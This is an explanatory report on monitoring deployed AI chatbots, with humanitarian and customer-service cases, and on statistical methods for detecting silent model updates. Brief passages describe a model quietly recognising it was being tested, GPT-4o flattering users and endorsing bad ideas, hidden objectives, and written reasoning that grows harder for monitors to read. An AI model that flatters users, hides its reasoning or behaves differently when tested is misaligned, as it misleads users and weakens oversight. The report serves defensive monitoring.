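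Every answer therefore links to its sources, and employees who know a policy well check what the bot says about it. The team found that projects need to budget time for this checking. The links work well for staff, who can open the policy and recognise that it is the wrong one. They would protect a refugee much less, because people often ask a chatbot when the official text is hard to find or understand. That makes it sensible to start with internal tools, though an employee who believes a wrong answer can still pass it on to aid recipients.

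### Guardrails in English and Farsi

Language makes all of these checks harder. Cole's prototype did worst in Somali and Sorani Kurdish, where its grammar was poorer and it was less likely to say that it had no answer. Cole adds that poor translations of the source material may be part of the cause, in which case a better model would not fully solve the problem. *SAFE AI Tools and Guidance* (McElhinney, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) advises testers to look for subtle mistranslations and dropped negations, which can reverse an instruction such as "do not sign this form" while the sentence still reads fluently.

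A deployer whose staff don't speak a language may hope that an automatic guardrail will catch such errors. Pakzad and Nissani tested whether guardrails work equally well in English and Farsi. They wrote 30 questions that asylum seekers or the officials who interview them might ask, and had a human check the Farsi translations. Three models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o and Mistral Small) answered every question in both languages, which gave 180 answers. Three guardrails then judged each answer twice, once against a safety policy in English and once against the same policy in Farsi. One of the researchers, who is fluent in Farsi and has worked on migration, scored the answers by hand.

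The two policies mean the same thing, so a guardrail should give the same verdict on an answer whichever one it uses. For the two guardrails that score on a five-point scale, the researchers counted only changes of two points or more.

| Guardrail | Verdicts that changed with the policy's language | Compared with the human scores |
|---|---|---|
| FlowJudge | 3 of 180 (2%) | Too lenient, by about 0.4 to 1.2 points on average |
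| Glider | 78 of 180 (43%) | Too strict, by about 0.5 to 1.8 points on average |
| GPT-5-nano (pass or fail) | About 27 of 180 (15%) | Failed 29 answers with the English policy and 20 with the Farsi one; the human failed 7 |

Pakzad and Nissani warn that FlowJudge, which appears to be the most reliable, may give stable scores only because it approves of nearly everything. The average scores support their warning. The human evaluator gave Mistral Small's answers 4.10 out of 5 in English and 3.55 in Farsi, while FlowJudge gave them about 4.5 and 4.7. A deployer who relied on FlowJudge would conclude that the Farsi service was better, although the human evaluator rated it worse.

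The guardrails' written explanations were sometimes wrong as well. Glider criticised an answer for misusing names that did not appear in it. GPT-5-nano sometimes confused the question with the answer, especially in Farsi. One question came from a person in Croatia who was thinking of buying a new phone after officials had told them to unlock theirs. The guardrail failed the answer for describing ways to evade the police.

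Another question was how long an Iranian in Milan had to appeal against a rejected asylum claim. The models gave figures of around 15 or 30 days, and their answers differed between English and Farsi. FlowJudge couldn't look up Italian law, yet it described an answer as fully compliant, clear and factual. This is a limit of the design more than of the language, because a guardrail can't verify a deadline unless it can consult a reliable source.

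In this small test, one person supplied all the human scores. FlowJudge and Glider ran only once, so some of Glider's changes may be random variation that would also appear between two English runs. Newer models have since replaced the ones that wrote the answers. The results don't give an error rate for today's guardrails, but they are a good reason to have a speaker of each language the service offers check any guardrail separately in that language.

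### An unrestricted chatbot in Rwanda

GiveDirectly, a charity that gives money to people in extreme poverty, chose to put few restrictions on its chatbot. In rural Rwanda, it offered a ChatGPT-powered assistant on WhatsApp to recipients of one-time transfers of about $1,000. GiveDirectly's *The robots work at night* (2026) reports 21,169 interactions from 832 people between November 2025 and April 2026, or about 25 per person. The count includes voice notes, photos and taps on menu buttons as well as written messages.

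GiveDirectly expected people to ask its chatbot about spending the transfer, business ideas and the programme itself, and they did. The charity read the messages and found that people also asked how to handle conflict with a spouse, which neighbours to be wary of, and "Why does my child cough at night?" A test set based on the programme's purpose would not have covered these unexpected questions.

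It also found three weaknesses. The models were inconsistent and often poor in Kinyarwanda, the language most of these users speak. Voice notes, which people with little schooling rely on, worked slowly and unreliably. And the models had much more information about the capital, Kigali, than about the villages where recipients live. GiveDirectly has not published error rates for any of these problems, so it's hard to tell how often recipients got wrong answers.

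For dangerous subjects, such as self-harm and abuse, the charity programmed the chatbot to reply only that the person should phone its call centre. Call centre staff also monitor conversations and can contact a recipient themselves. These safeguards probably work less well in Kinyarwanda if the software that flags messages handles the language as poorly as the model that answers them. They also depend on the call centre's opening hours. Chatbot use peaked at around nine in the evening, and telling someone to phone then helps little if the centre is closed until morning.

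Much bad advice would not trigger a safeguard. A commenter on *What 21,000 WhatsApp messages reveal about AI utility in extreme poverty contexts*, GiveDirectly's account of the pilot, put a recipient's question about which business has quick profits to another AI model, Claude Sonnet, which suggested poultry farming. The commenter pointed out that this could be a decent idea in many villages, but a huge liability for someone without disease treatment, proper housing for the birds or protection from theft. Such an answer isn't false, and the harm appears only months later, when the birds die and the transfer is gone.

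GiveDirectly's next steps could detect this kind of harm. It is comparing different instructions for the chatbot, and then plans to compare people who receive only cash with people who also receive the chatbot. GiveDirectly says it will not expand the service unless the second group is measurably better off, which is a stricter standard than most deployers set. The comparison uses averages, though, so it could miss a few families who lost everything on chickens while others did slightly better.

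### Whether staff should read the messages

GiveDirectly thinks recipients trust the chatbot partly because it is not human. In a close-knit village, people can ask it about a marriage or a debt without a neighbour finding out. But GiveDirectly staff may read these conversations, a tension the charity acknowledges. It tells people about this possibility when they enrol, removes identifying details before analysis, and makes clear that using the chatbot does not affect payments.

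Critics on the forum doubted that this was enough. One questioned whether people with little education could truly consent when the organisation asking was also giving them money. Cole writes that users may not understand that the company providing the model also receives their messages, or how others may use them later. Recipients may know that the chatbot is optional and still feel that refusing would seem ungrateful. Months after enrolment, they may also have forgotten that other people can read what they write.

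Removing names from messages offers only partial protection. A message about a husband who runs the only mill in the village identifies him to anyone who knows the place. Call centre staff also can't phone a person in danger without knowing who they are, so somebody has to be able to link their message to a name.

The case for reading users' conversations is still stronger than the case against, as long as the charity offers the chatbot under its own name. Without reading them, GiveDirectly would not have learned that parents were asking about sick children, and Signpost's protection officers would not have noticed the orders. A user who describes abuse to a service run by an aid organisation may reasonably expect someone there to respond. If nobody reads the conversations, the organisation protects its users' privacy, but the only response they get is the model's.

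But this justifies only as much reading as the purpose requires. A few trained safeguarding staff could see flagged conversations with names attached, while quality checkers see only a sample without names or places. The chatbot could tell users at enrolment that staff may read their conversations, and remind them whenever a conversation turns to violence or health. Signpost adds two sensible rules: a bot should identify itself as a bot, and nobody should train it on clients' personal data.

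The pilot produced about 117 interactions a day, which a small team can read in full. If 100,000 recipients wrote at the same rate, there would be about 14,000 a day, and staff would see only those that software selected for them. If the software missed a distressed message, staff would not see it, even if the user wanted them to.

### When the reviewers are the problem

Reading outputs helps only if reviewers judge them consistently. In the best-documented example, Abilov, Zhang and colleagues (2025, *Operationalizing AI for Good*) built a smaller language model that picks out news reports of violence affecting aid work. They built it for Insecurity Insight, which supplies such information to aid agencies. The system is not a chatbot and does not use a general-purpose model, but it is useful here because the researchers published what happened after launch.

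Insecurity Insight designed its system around the time its staff had to review articles. It first wanted the model to find at least 85% of relevant English articles, but its experts would then have had to review an estimated 951 articles a week instead of 46. They chose a stricter setting that left about 367 to review. In the test data, this raised precision, the share of selected articles that were relevant, to 90%, but the model found only about 40% of the relevant articles, a share that could have been higher with a larger team of reviewers.

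Four months after launch, the system looked successful because it surfaced 3.6 times as many confirmed relevant articles as the old one, including articles in French and Arabic, which the old one could not handle. But in the last month of data, precision fell in all three languages. Abilov and colleagues attribute this to changes in the incoming news, a form of drift. In response, they gave Insecurity Insight a procedure for monitoring the model continuously and instructions for retraining it on newly labelled articles.

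A much larger drop had a different cause, mistakes in the reviewers' labels. The model also sorted articles by subject, and its F1 score for English articles on food security fell from 0.679 in testing to 0.014 in live use. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision with the share of relevant articles found. The researchers found that the reviewers had received unclear guidance and had left out labels they should have applied. The score therefore showed almost nothing about the model, and retraining on those labels would have taught it the reviewers' mistakes.

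If one of an aid organisation's moderators counts "you should go to the clinic" as directive language and another doesn't, the chatbot's recorded failure rate can double when the second moderator goes on leave. The organisation could find the difference by occasionally giving both moderators the same 50 conversations and comparing their verdicts.

### The monitoring stage of SAFE AI

Until recently each organisation had to decide for itself how often to check its chatbot and what to do with the results. *A Governance Framework for Humanitarians using AI* (McElhinney, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) sets out a common procedure, called SAFE AI. The British government funded the framework, which sorts systems into three tiers of risk. Its fourth and last stage covers deployment and monitoring.

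Before launch, the organisation names a person accountable for the system and tells the affected community what the chatbot does, what it doesn't do and how to challenge it. A complaints channel must work from the first day, with staff who can act on complaints. A public record, the Transparency Card, lists the agreed thresholds and every later incident and decision.

McElhinney and colleagues require a full reassessment at least every three months for a chatbot in one of the two higher tiers that serves affected people, and at least every six months for a low-volume internal tool. For any generative system, staff should also read a selection of outputs every month, because metrics alone may not reveal a change in them. Staff should update the Transparency Card after a model update or a supplier change, and reassess the system immediately after a serious change in the system, its users or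 the surrounding crisis, such as the closure of a registration office.

SAFE AI's definition of an incident includes both confirmed harm and credibly suspected harm. This suits aid work, where victims may have left the area before anyone can investigate. An organisation that has recorded no incidents over a long period should question whether its reporting works.

Each review ends in one of five decisions. The examples below apply them to an imaginary chatbot that tells refugees where to register.

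| Decision | When it might apply |
|---|---|
| Continue without change | All measurements are within the agreed limits |
| Adjust how staff operate it | Nobody has been answering the complaints line |
| Escalate to the supplier | Answers in Dari have become worse since a model update |
| Pause | The bot keeps sending people to a closed office and nobody knows why |
| Decommission | No available model works safely in the main local language |

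Pausing a chatbot is harder for an aid organisation than it was for DPD, whose customers could still wait for their parcels. Refugees may have no other source of information, so McElhinney and colleagues require the organisation to warn them in advance and tell them what they can use instead. In an emergency, giving notice conflicts with the need to pause quickly, because the chatbot keeps giving wrong directions in the meantime. Signpost's early arrangement suggests that an organisation that still has moderators available can put them back between the model and the user the same day, and announce the slower service afterwards.

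SAFE AI is voluntary, and the organisations that use it still judge their own systems. McElhinney and colleagues plan independent audits for a second phase, which did not yet exist in May 2026. CDAC Network's *The governance gap in humanitarian AI* argues for such audits by comparing AI with aircraft and medicines, whose safety is checked by someone other than the maker. The comparison is fair, but airlines and drug companies can pay for inspections from their sales. One participant in a discussion that Cole cites said that 2 to 3% of their organisation's budget had to cover all its IT and data work. Unless donors pay for monitoring separately, a charity with a budget like that will find it easier to launch a chatbot than to read its conversations every month.

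## Why opaque models are hard to track, and how changes in them are detected

SAFE AI expects aid organisations to record every model update, but a developer or vendor may update a model without announcing it. Looking inside the model won't reveal such a silent update, so the deployer has to notice that the answers have changed.

### What nobody can read in the parameters

Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, contrasts language models with ordinary software. A food delivery app lets a customer tip the driver because a programmer wrote that function. A language model's behaviour comes from its parameters, billions of numbers that training adjusts little by little, and none of them is labelled "late refunds". An engineer can search an ordinary program for the refund rule and see what it does on day 37, but the people who trained a language model have to ask it the question, even though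 they have every parameter. Language models are opaque in the sense that nobody can list their failure modes by inspecting their parameters, so people infer those failures from samples of the models' behaviour.

Opacity also rules out the usual way of checking an update. With ordinary software, programmers compare the old code with the new line by line, and a change to the login page rarely affects refunds. Changes to a model are much harder to contain. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) trained a small Llama model a little further on computer code, then found with a statistical test that its continuations of Wikipedia articles had changed too. A developer who improves a model's coding ability could unintentionally alter how it answers asylum seekers.

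Most deployers see only a model's input and output text. Those who buy from a vendor may not even see the full instructions the model receives. Workshop participants described this to Rao and colleagues as "information asymmetry in monitoring". Extra information can make a large difference. In an exercise cited by Rao and colleagues, several teams tried to uncover a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data, and the team without them failed.

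### Reading a model's internal activity

While it processes text, a model computes long lists of numbers called activations, which encode what it has worked out so far. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to translate activations into words. The method trains two copies of the model together. One copy writes a description of an activation, and the other reconstructs the activation from the description alone. If the reconstruction is close, the description must have carried much of the information in the activation.

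The description may be false, because the training rewards only the reconstruction. The researchers therefore checked their findings with other methods. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, they found cases in which the model had recognised a test without mentioning it in its output. In a separate benchmark, AI agents that used the translations could sometimes work out how a deliberately misaligned model had gone wrong, even without its training data.

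Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) explains that Anthropic's team has shifted from trying to understand models completely to work that can improve safety within 6 to 18 months. Anthropic now uses translations of internal activity in monitors it runs in production, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar shift by Google DeepMind's team a year earlier. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute calls the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques "poorly understood".

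One reason for urgency is that a model's written output may reveal less over time. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can read it. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down the steps. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

These tools offer a shop or an aid organisation little direct help. A deployer that reaches the model over the internet does not receive its activations. One that runs an open model on its own computers could apply the published code, but would need specialists to interpret the results. The tools also target problems such as hidden intentions, so they may find nothing suspicious when a model repeats an outdated returns policy. Deployers therefore still depend on samples of behaviour, which show only how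 the model behaved on the day they were taken.

### Updates that nobody announced

The best-known evidence of change comes from 2023, when Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou put the same questions to GPT-4 in March and June. In the first version of *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, they reported that GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers had fallen from 98% to 2%, and that the share of its programs that ran without editing had fallen from 52% to 10%.

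Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, pointed out that every number in the first test was prime, so a model could score 100% by always answering "prime", or zero by always answering "not prime", without doing any mathematics. The researchers who ran the test later added numbers that were not prime. On the revised test, accuracy fell from 84% for the older version to 51% for the newer one, about what a model would score by always giving the same answer. In the programming test, many answers failed only because the newer version had put formatting marks around its code.

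The critics were right that the original scores did not show a loss of ability, but a deployer also needs to know when a model's behavior changes. If a deployer's software had run GPT-4's code automatically, the formatting marks would have caused errors even when the code itself was correct.

A vendor can also make the change. The National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, offered a chatbot called Tessa that gave prewritten replies. In May 2023 the charity took it offline after users reported that it was giving dieting advice, which can be dangerous for people with an eating disorder. According to news reports at the time, the vendor, Cass, had added generative AI to its software, which the charity said it had not agreed to. The charity had apparently begun deploying a language model without knowing it, so it had no reason to test for invented advice.

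Sometimes a developer tests an update and still misses a problem. OpenAI changed GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw the change three days later, because the model had started to flatter users and endorse bad ideas. OpenAI later said that its standard tests and a small user trial had looked good. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway.

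Answers can also get worse while the model stays the same. In September 2025 Anthropic published an account of three faults in the systems that run Claude. One sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs, and in the worst hour it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Anthropic's tests did not detect the problems users reported, partly because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes. The faults affected different hardware at different times, so one customer could see poor answers while another saw none.

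*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports two tests of ChatGPT-5, run two months apart under the same model name. By the second test, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. OpenAI can point that name to a newer version whenever it chooses, so a deployer that used it had in effect agreed to such changes, but would not have known when one happened.

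In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) give a rough idea of how often models change. For more than four months they sent hourly requests to 189 endpoints, each a particular model served by a particular provider, and found 37 likely changes. At six of the ten providers, the rate ranged from 0.8 to 2.2 changes per endpoint per year. Nobody outside the providers can confirm these changes, and the method doesn't show whether any made the answers worse.

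### How a replacement changes the failures

Replacing one model with another can change what kinds of failures occur as well as how many. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models, takes the factual questions that a model doesn't answer correctly and measures the share on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of admitting it didn't know. In autumn 2026, the share was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

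Suppose a shop's assistant receives 100 questions a week that neither Opus 5.5 nor Gemini 4 Carbon can answer, and that both models guess as often as they did in the test. With Opus, 50 customers would get an invented answer and 50 would be told that the assistant has no answer. With Carbon, 11 would get an invented answer and 89 would be told there is none, so the shop would have to handle 39 more questions itself. Switching from Carbon to Opus would therefore raise the recorded resolution rate, and a manager could mistake the extra invented answers for progress. The real numbers would depend on the shop's documents, since the test measures recall of facts from memory.

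Software that reads a model's output can also break. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a small manual test in which several Claude models did the same programming tasks. Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript when the task called for Python, and Opus 4.5 put extra fields around the data it returned, but database functions stayed stable. If an order lookup expects data in one exact format, extra fields could make every lookup fail, even if the new model interpreted each customer's request correctly.

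*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) found that a model's successor can inherit a flaw in a different form. Models from five providers decided whether and how much to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in name and university. The older models gave more money to graduates of elite universities. Their successors also favored these graduates, but one did so in deciding whether to invest, not in how much. A deployer that kept measuring only the amount would have concluded that the bias was gone.

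### Failures that trigger no alarm

Most companies monitor whether their software responds, how quickly, and how often it reports an error. A fluent wrong answer passes all these checks. In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) sorts failures into six classes and examines how people discovered 36 publicly documented incidents. In 19 of them (53%), no alarm went off, and someone found the problem through a complaint, an audit or a manual review.

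| Class | How it might look in an online shop | Incidents without an alarm | Median time to detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model drift | Refund answers change after a provider's update | 2 of 4 | 120 hours |
| Infrastructure | The chat times out on a busy day | 0 of 4 | 2 hours |
| Integration | The search returns an outdated policy | 4 of 10 | 48 hours |
| Evaluation | The model judge passes wrong answers | 5 of 5 | 720 hours |
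| Safety and compliance | The assistant reveals a stranger's address | 8 of 13 | 72 hours |
| Operational | An alarm goes to someone who has left | No documented incidents | Not known |

The contrast between infrastructure and evaluation failures is plausible, because crashes are easier to notice than broken tests. The exact figures are less reliable. Bajaj defines evaluation failures as ones that set off no alarm, so their 100% rate is true by definition. Without them, the overall share falls to 14 of 31, or 45%. Bajaj also labelled the incidents alone, though a second person checked 20 of them, and the collection includes the British Post Office's Horizon accounting system, which was not an AI system in the usual sense. Four cases of drift are too few to estimate how often drift goes unnoticed.

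### Pinning a version

The simplest protection against change is to pin the version. The deployer requests a model by an exact name, often with a date in it, instead of a general name that the provider can redirect to a newer model. Software can record the model's name and the date of each answer, so that staff can later match a rise in complaints to a change of version.

Providers can still retire a pinned model. Facchini audited four models in September 2025. A year later, their providers had retired two and withdrawn a third from the service Facchini used. The fourth still ran under the same name, but the extra investment it gave to graduates of elite universities had shrunk to about four fifths of its original size. Providers promised zero to six months' notice of changes, but failed to give the promised notice in both cases Facchini could check.

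A provider can change the safety filters, default settings or hardware without changing the model. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) warns that keeping a model's parameters fixed does not guarantee that its behavior will stay the same. When its tests were repeated two months later, one measured bias had halved while a related one had not changed. An average over many kinds of question could hide a change like that, so it is worth reporting results for refunds, deliveries and handoffs separately.

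*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an experiment on AI agents in which a dated version of GPT-4o acted as the evaluator. The effect under study averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May and was exactly zero in all eight runs in June. A check found that the procedure and the model's name were the same, and the paper calls a silent update "the only plausible explanation". That is slightly overstated, because a real effect rarely falls to exactly zero in every run, and a program that could no longer read GPT-4o's replies might produce the same result.

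A deployer can avoid most of these problems by running an open model on its own computers, as the Norwegian Refugee Council did with its internal chatbot. The deployer then decides when the model changes, but it also has to maintain the servers and install improvements. Deployers that rely on a provider to run the model need a way to detect changes without access to the provider's systems.

### Replaying a fixed set of tests

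A deployer can store a set of test conversations, run them through the assistant every day and count how many it passes. *PRISM* (Chaitanya and Gundakaram, 2026) describes how Yellow.ai, a vendor of customer service assistants, does this. A language model reads the business's requirements and writes the tests, which staff then edit. Each test contains a customer's messages, a list of things the assistant must do, and prepared replies from the tools, so that no test cancels a real subscription. After the simulated conversation, a language model checks each item on the list, and the assistant passes only if it has done everything.

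The tests look for failures to follow a procedure. Before any repairs, 34% of failures were skipped tool calls, such as approving a refund without looking up the order. In another 28%, the assistant jumped to the last step, such as handing the customer to a human without first trying to help. It broke an explicit rule in 22% and did the steps in the wrong order in 16%. Software can detect many of these failures without knowing whether the answer was true, because the record lists which tools the assistant called and when.

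Yellow.ai replayed the tests for 35 assistants every day for three weeks, a total of 735 daily runs. In 728 of them (99%), the assistant passed every test. The other seven involved four assistants, and PRISM rewrote the relevant instructions within a day. The 99% figure, which Chaitanya and Gundakaram call "production reliability", measures only test results. Measuring how often the assistants helped real customers requires a sample of live conversations.

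The seven failed runs could also have failed by chance, without any change in the models. The average assistant had 52 tests, so the 735 runs contained about 38,000 simulated conversations. If an unchanged assistant failed a test at random once in 5,500 attempts, about seven runs would contain a failure. The assistants also started with instructions that PRISM had revised until they passed, so chance could only lower their scores. Running each failed test several more times before rewriting anything would have helped distinguish a lasting change from bad luck.

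The results are also uncertain because GPT-4.1 served as both the assistant and the judge, so if OpenAI changed the model, the tests and the grading could shift together. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) found that AI reviewers' verdicts on scientific papers depend on the model version, and recommends checking any pass mark against human decisions for each new version. A deployer can do this by having the judge regrade the same few dozen human-graded conversations after every update.

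### When a lower score means something

Suppose the shop's assistant passed 190 of 200 test prompts last month and passes 180 today. To judge whether it has become worse, the shop can calculate a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the assistant had not changed. If the p-value is small, chance is a poor explanation for the drop.

If last month's prompts and today's were two separate random samples of 200, the shop would compare the two pass rates, 95% and 90%. The pass rate over both months is 92.5%, so the standard error of the difference is √(0.925 × 0.075 × (1/200 + 1/200)), or about 2.6 percentage points. The observed difference of 5 points is 1.9 times the standard error, which gives a p-value of about 0.06. Many people would call this inconclusive because the usual threshold is 0.05.

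But the shop used the same 200 prompts both times, so it can compare each prompt with itself. It can set aside prompts that passed twice or failed twice, because they aren't evidence of a change in either direction. If the assistant is unchanged, each remaining prompt is as likely to have gone from fail to pass as from pass to fail, like a coin toss. If ten prompts changed and all ten are new failures, the probability of all ten changing in the same direction by chance is 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.002. This is the exact version of McNemar's test.

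The same fall from 190 to 180 can also hide changes in both directions:

| New failures | Old failures that now pass | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.002 |
| 15 | 5 | 0.04 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.10 |

A shop that stores only the total can't tell these cases apart, so it should keep the result for every prompt. The ten new failures are also more useful than the p-value for fixing the problem. If eight of them concern late returns, staff can start by checking how the model handles those.

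### Why one run is not enough

Some answers change even when the model doesn't. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* notes that in the 2023 study of GPT-4, the same version gave different answers to 2.8% and 7.0% of repeated questions. At those rates, about 6 to 14 of the shop's 200 answers would differ on a second run without any update, though not every different answer turns a pass into a failure.

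Turning off the deliberate randomness in word choice reduces this variation but doesn't remove it. Chauvin and colleagues explain that a provider's computers process many customers' requests together, and the other requests in the group can slightly alter the arithmetic. Successive requests may also go to different machines. When two words are almost equally likely, a tiny numerical difference can determine which one the model picks, and that word affects the rest of the answer.

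Repeated runs average out this variation and catch occasional failures that a single run would probably miss. If the shop runs each prompt ten times, it can compare the prompt's pass rate before and after the update, say 10 out of 10 and 7 out of 10, and average these differences over the 200 prompts. It should not treat the 2,000 runs as independent tests, because ten answers about the same late coat give it a lot of information about late coats but none about lost parcels.

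Baseline runs should also cover more than one day. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) compared scores that chatbots gave to the same political questions. For every model, answers differed more between consecutive days than between two runs on the same day. The chatbots could search the web and the runs took place shortly before an election, so the news may explain part of this. Still, a team that collects all its baseline answers in one afternoon will probably underestimate the normal variation and mistake ordinary daily differences for a model update.

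### Comparing the outputs themselves

Replaying tests requires someone to decide in advance what counts as a pass, so it can miss problems nobody wrote a test for, as happened with flattery at OpenAI. A two-sample test doesn't require grading any answers. The deployer collects many answers to the same prompts at two different times and checks whether both sets could have come from the same model.

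Gao and colleagues use a measure called the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. It starts from a function k that scores how similar two answers are. Their preferred version compares two answers to the same prompt position by position and counts the matching characters or word fragments. If P is the old model and Q the new one, then

MMD(P, Q) = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2E[k(p, q)]

Here p and p′ are two answers from the old model, q and q′ are two from the new one, and E is the average over all such pairs. The formula compares the similarity within each set of answers with the similarity between the sets. Suppose two old answers match in 30% of positions on average, two new ones in 34%, and an old and a new one in 22%. The MMD is then 0.30 + 0.34 − 2 × 0.22 = 0.20. If nothing had changed, all three averages would be about equal and the result would be close to zero.

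Because of random variation, the MMD will rarely be exactly zero. To find out how large it can get by chance, the deployer mixes the two sets of answers, splits them at random into two new sets and calculates the MMD again, perhaps 1,000 times. If only 4 of the 1,000 random splits give a value at least as large as the original, the p-value is about 0.004.

Gao and colleagues tried this on models they had altered themselves, for example by storing the parameters less precisely, which makes a model cheaper to run. With 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test detected the typical alteration 77.4% of the time. They then checked 31 commercial endpoints that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Each check cost less than a dollar. Eleven endpoints, including all of Perplexity's, gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published models. Only two of the nine providers had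 disclosed a modification that would affect the answers.

Answers can change without getting worse. On a programming test, the MMD between two endpoints explained only about 39% of the variation in the gap between their scores. An assistant that starts every reply with "Certainly" could set off an alarm while giving the same correct advice. After an alarm, it therefore makes sense to rerun the graded tests and read some of the new answers rather than switch the assistant off.

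*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) had much less success with the same method. When smaller models were stored less precisely, the test usually detected the change only about 5% of the time, which is hardly better than chance. The paper also found large differences between copies of one model running on different software, and concluded that the test's results can't be fully trusted. These software differences are a serious problem for someone accusing a provider of secretly substituting a model. They matter less to a deployer comparing this month's answers with last month's, because it also wants to know when the serving software changes.

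### Cheaper and more sensitive tests

Later methods are designed to detect smaller changes with fewer requests. *DiFR* (2025) describes a method from the same year that compares the provider's single answer to each prompt with typically 100 answers from a trusted copy of the model. If both are the same model, the provider's answer should be equally likely to have any rank among the copy's answers. The method requires a copy of the model, so it works for Llama but not for Claude or GPT.

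Chauvin and colleagues' method doesn't require a copy of the model. Before a model outputs a word fragment, it calculates a probability for every candidate, and some providers return the highest of these probabilities with the answer. The researchers send the single letter "x", ask for one fragment in reply, repeat this several times and compare the average log probabilities with earlier ones. An hourly check would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for the MMD test. Given an altered model and an unaltered one, the method would give the altered model a higher score for signs of change about 92% of the time, compared with 67% for the MMD test. But only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, returned the probabilities.

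*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes B3IT, a method that avoids this limit. It searches for prompts to which the model gives two replies almost equally often. On such a prompt, even a tiny change to the model can eliminate a reply that used to appear about half the time. B3IT needs only the text of the replies, but in the paper's tests it performed about as well as the methods that use probabilities, at a thirtieth of the cost of the next best text-only method.

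A shop that buys its assistant from a vendor may have access only to the chat window, and so be unable to send a bare "x" to the model. It can still save the assistant's answers to 25 typical questions each week and run the MMD test on them. That test covers the whole product, so it will also pick up the shop's own changes, such as an edit to its returns page. Staff need to take a new baseline after each deliberate edit so they don't investigate changes they made themselves.

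For assistants that can act, the choice of tool may matter more than the wording. *AgentProv* (2026) applies the MMD to the actions a model selects in a set of standard situations. For example, an assistant that used to look up the order before 98 of 100 test refunds might now do so before only 85. Its messages to customers could read the same as before, even though it pays 13 more refunds in every hundred without checking the date.

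## Finding failures in live conversations and tracing their cause

A deployer has to inspect live conversations to learn what an assistant told customers, because replaying stored prompts can reveal that the assistant has changed but not what it said to them. A deployer with many customers can't read every conversation, so it has to choose which ones to examine, and its records limit how well it can judge them.

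### What the log has to contain

A transcript of the coat conversation shows that the assistant promised a refund on day 37, but not why. To trace the error, staff need the passages the search returned, every tool call with its result, the guardrails' decisions, and the versions of the model and its instructions. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) reports that the digital bank Nubank records the inputs, outputs, response time and errors of every tool call. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a financial platform whose log also lists the scores of the candidate help articles and the business rules that matched the customer's situation.

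The log also needs to include the policy in force at the time. If the shop cuts its returns window from 30 days to 14 on Monday, a correct answer from Sunday will look wrong to anyone who checks it against the new policy. The log needs to show what the customer saw as well, which can differ from what the model wrote, for instance when other software adds a card with order details.

Some failures, such as a confirmed refund that never arrives, become apparent only weeks later, so the shop must not delete conversations too soon. Nubank masks sensitive fields, restricts access to the logs and sets retention periods to match legal requirements. A shop that masks names should still keep a well-protected record of which account each conversation belongs to, so that it can tell a customer that an answer was wrong.

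### What users' behaviour reveals

The easiest way to choose conversations to review is to look for signs of trouble, but each sign misses some failures. Low ratings identify some customers who noticed a problem, but a customer who believes a false refund promise will probably rate the conversation highly. A long conversation may be one in which the assistant made no progress, or one in which it sorted out a complicated order. Looking for long conversations would also miss the wrong answer about the coat, which took a single message. Requests for a human identify customers who are stuck and know they can ask, but they miss customers who give up and include people who always prefer to talk to a person.

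More worryingly, a count of thumbs-down clicks will tend to leave out some of the worst answers and the least experienced users. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026), participants readily chose the thumbs-down for an unhelpful answer, but when the problem seemed serious or potentially harmful, some skipped the buttons and looked for another way to report it. *Feedback by Design* (2026) found that inexperienced users often abandoned a disappointing chat because they did not know they could give feedback.

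Software can combine several signals into one score for a session. *TRACE* (2026) gives a weight of 1.0 to explicit signals, such as a thumbs-down, a failed tool call or an abrupt end to the session. Implicit signals, such as a rephrased question or signs of frustration, get 0.8 or 0.5. The method multiplies each weight by the detector's confidence and keeps the highest result. A session goes on to root-cause analysis if it scores at least 0.7 or contains an explicit signal. Because the score is the highest result and not the sum, a session with only four signals of weight 0.5 cannot score above 0.5, even if all four clearly indicate the same problem.

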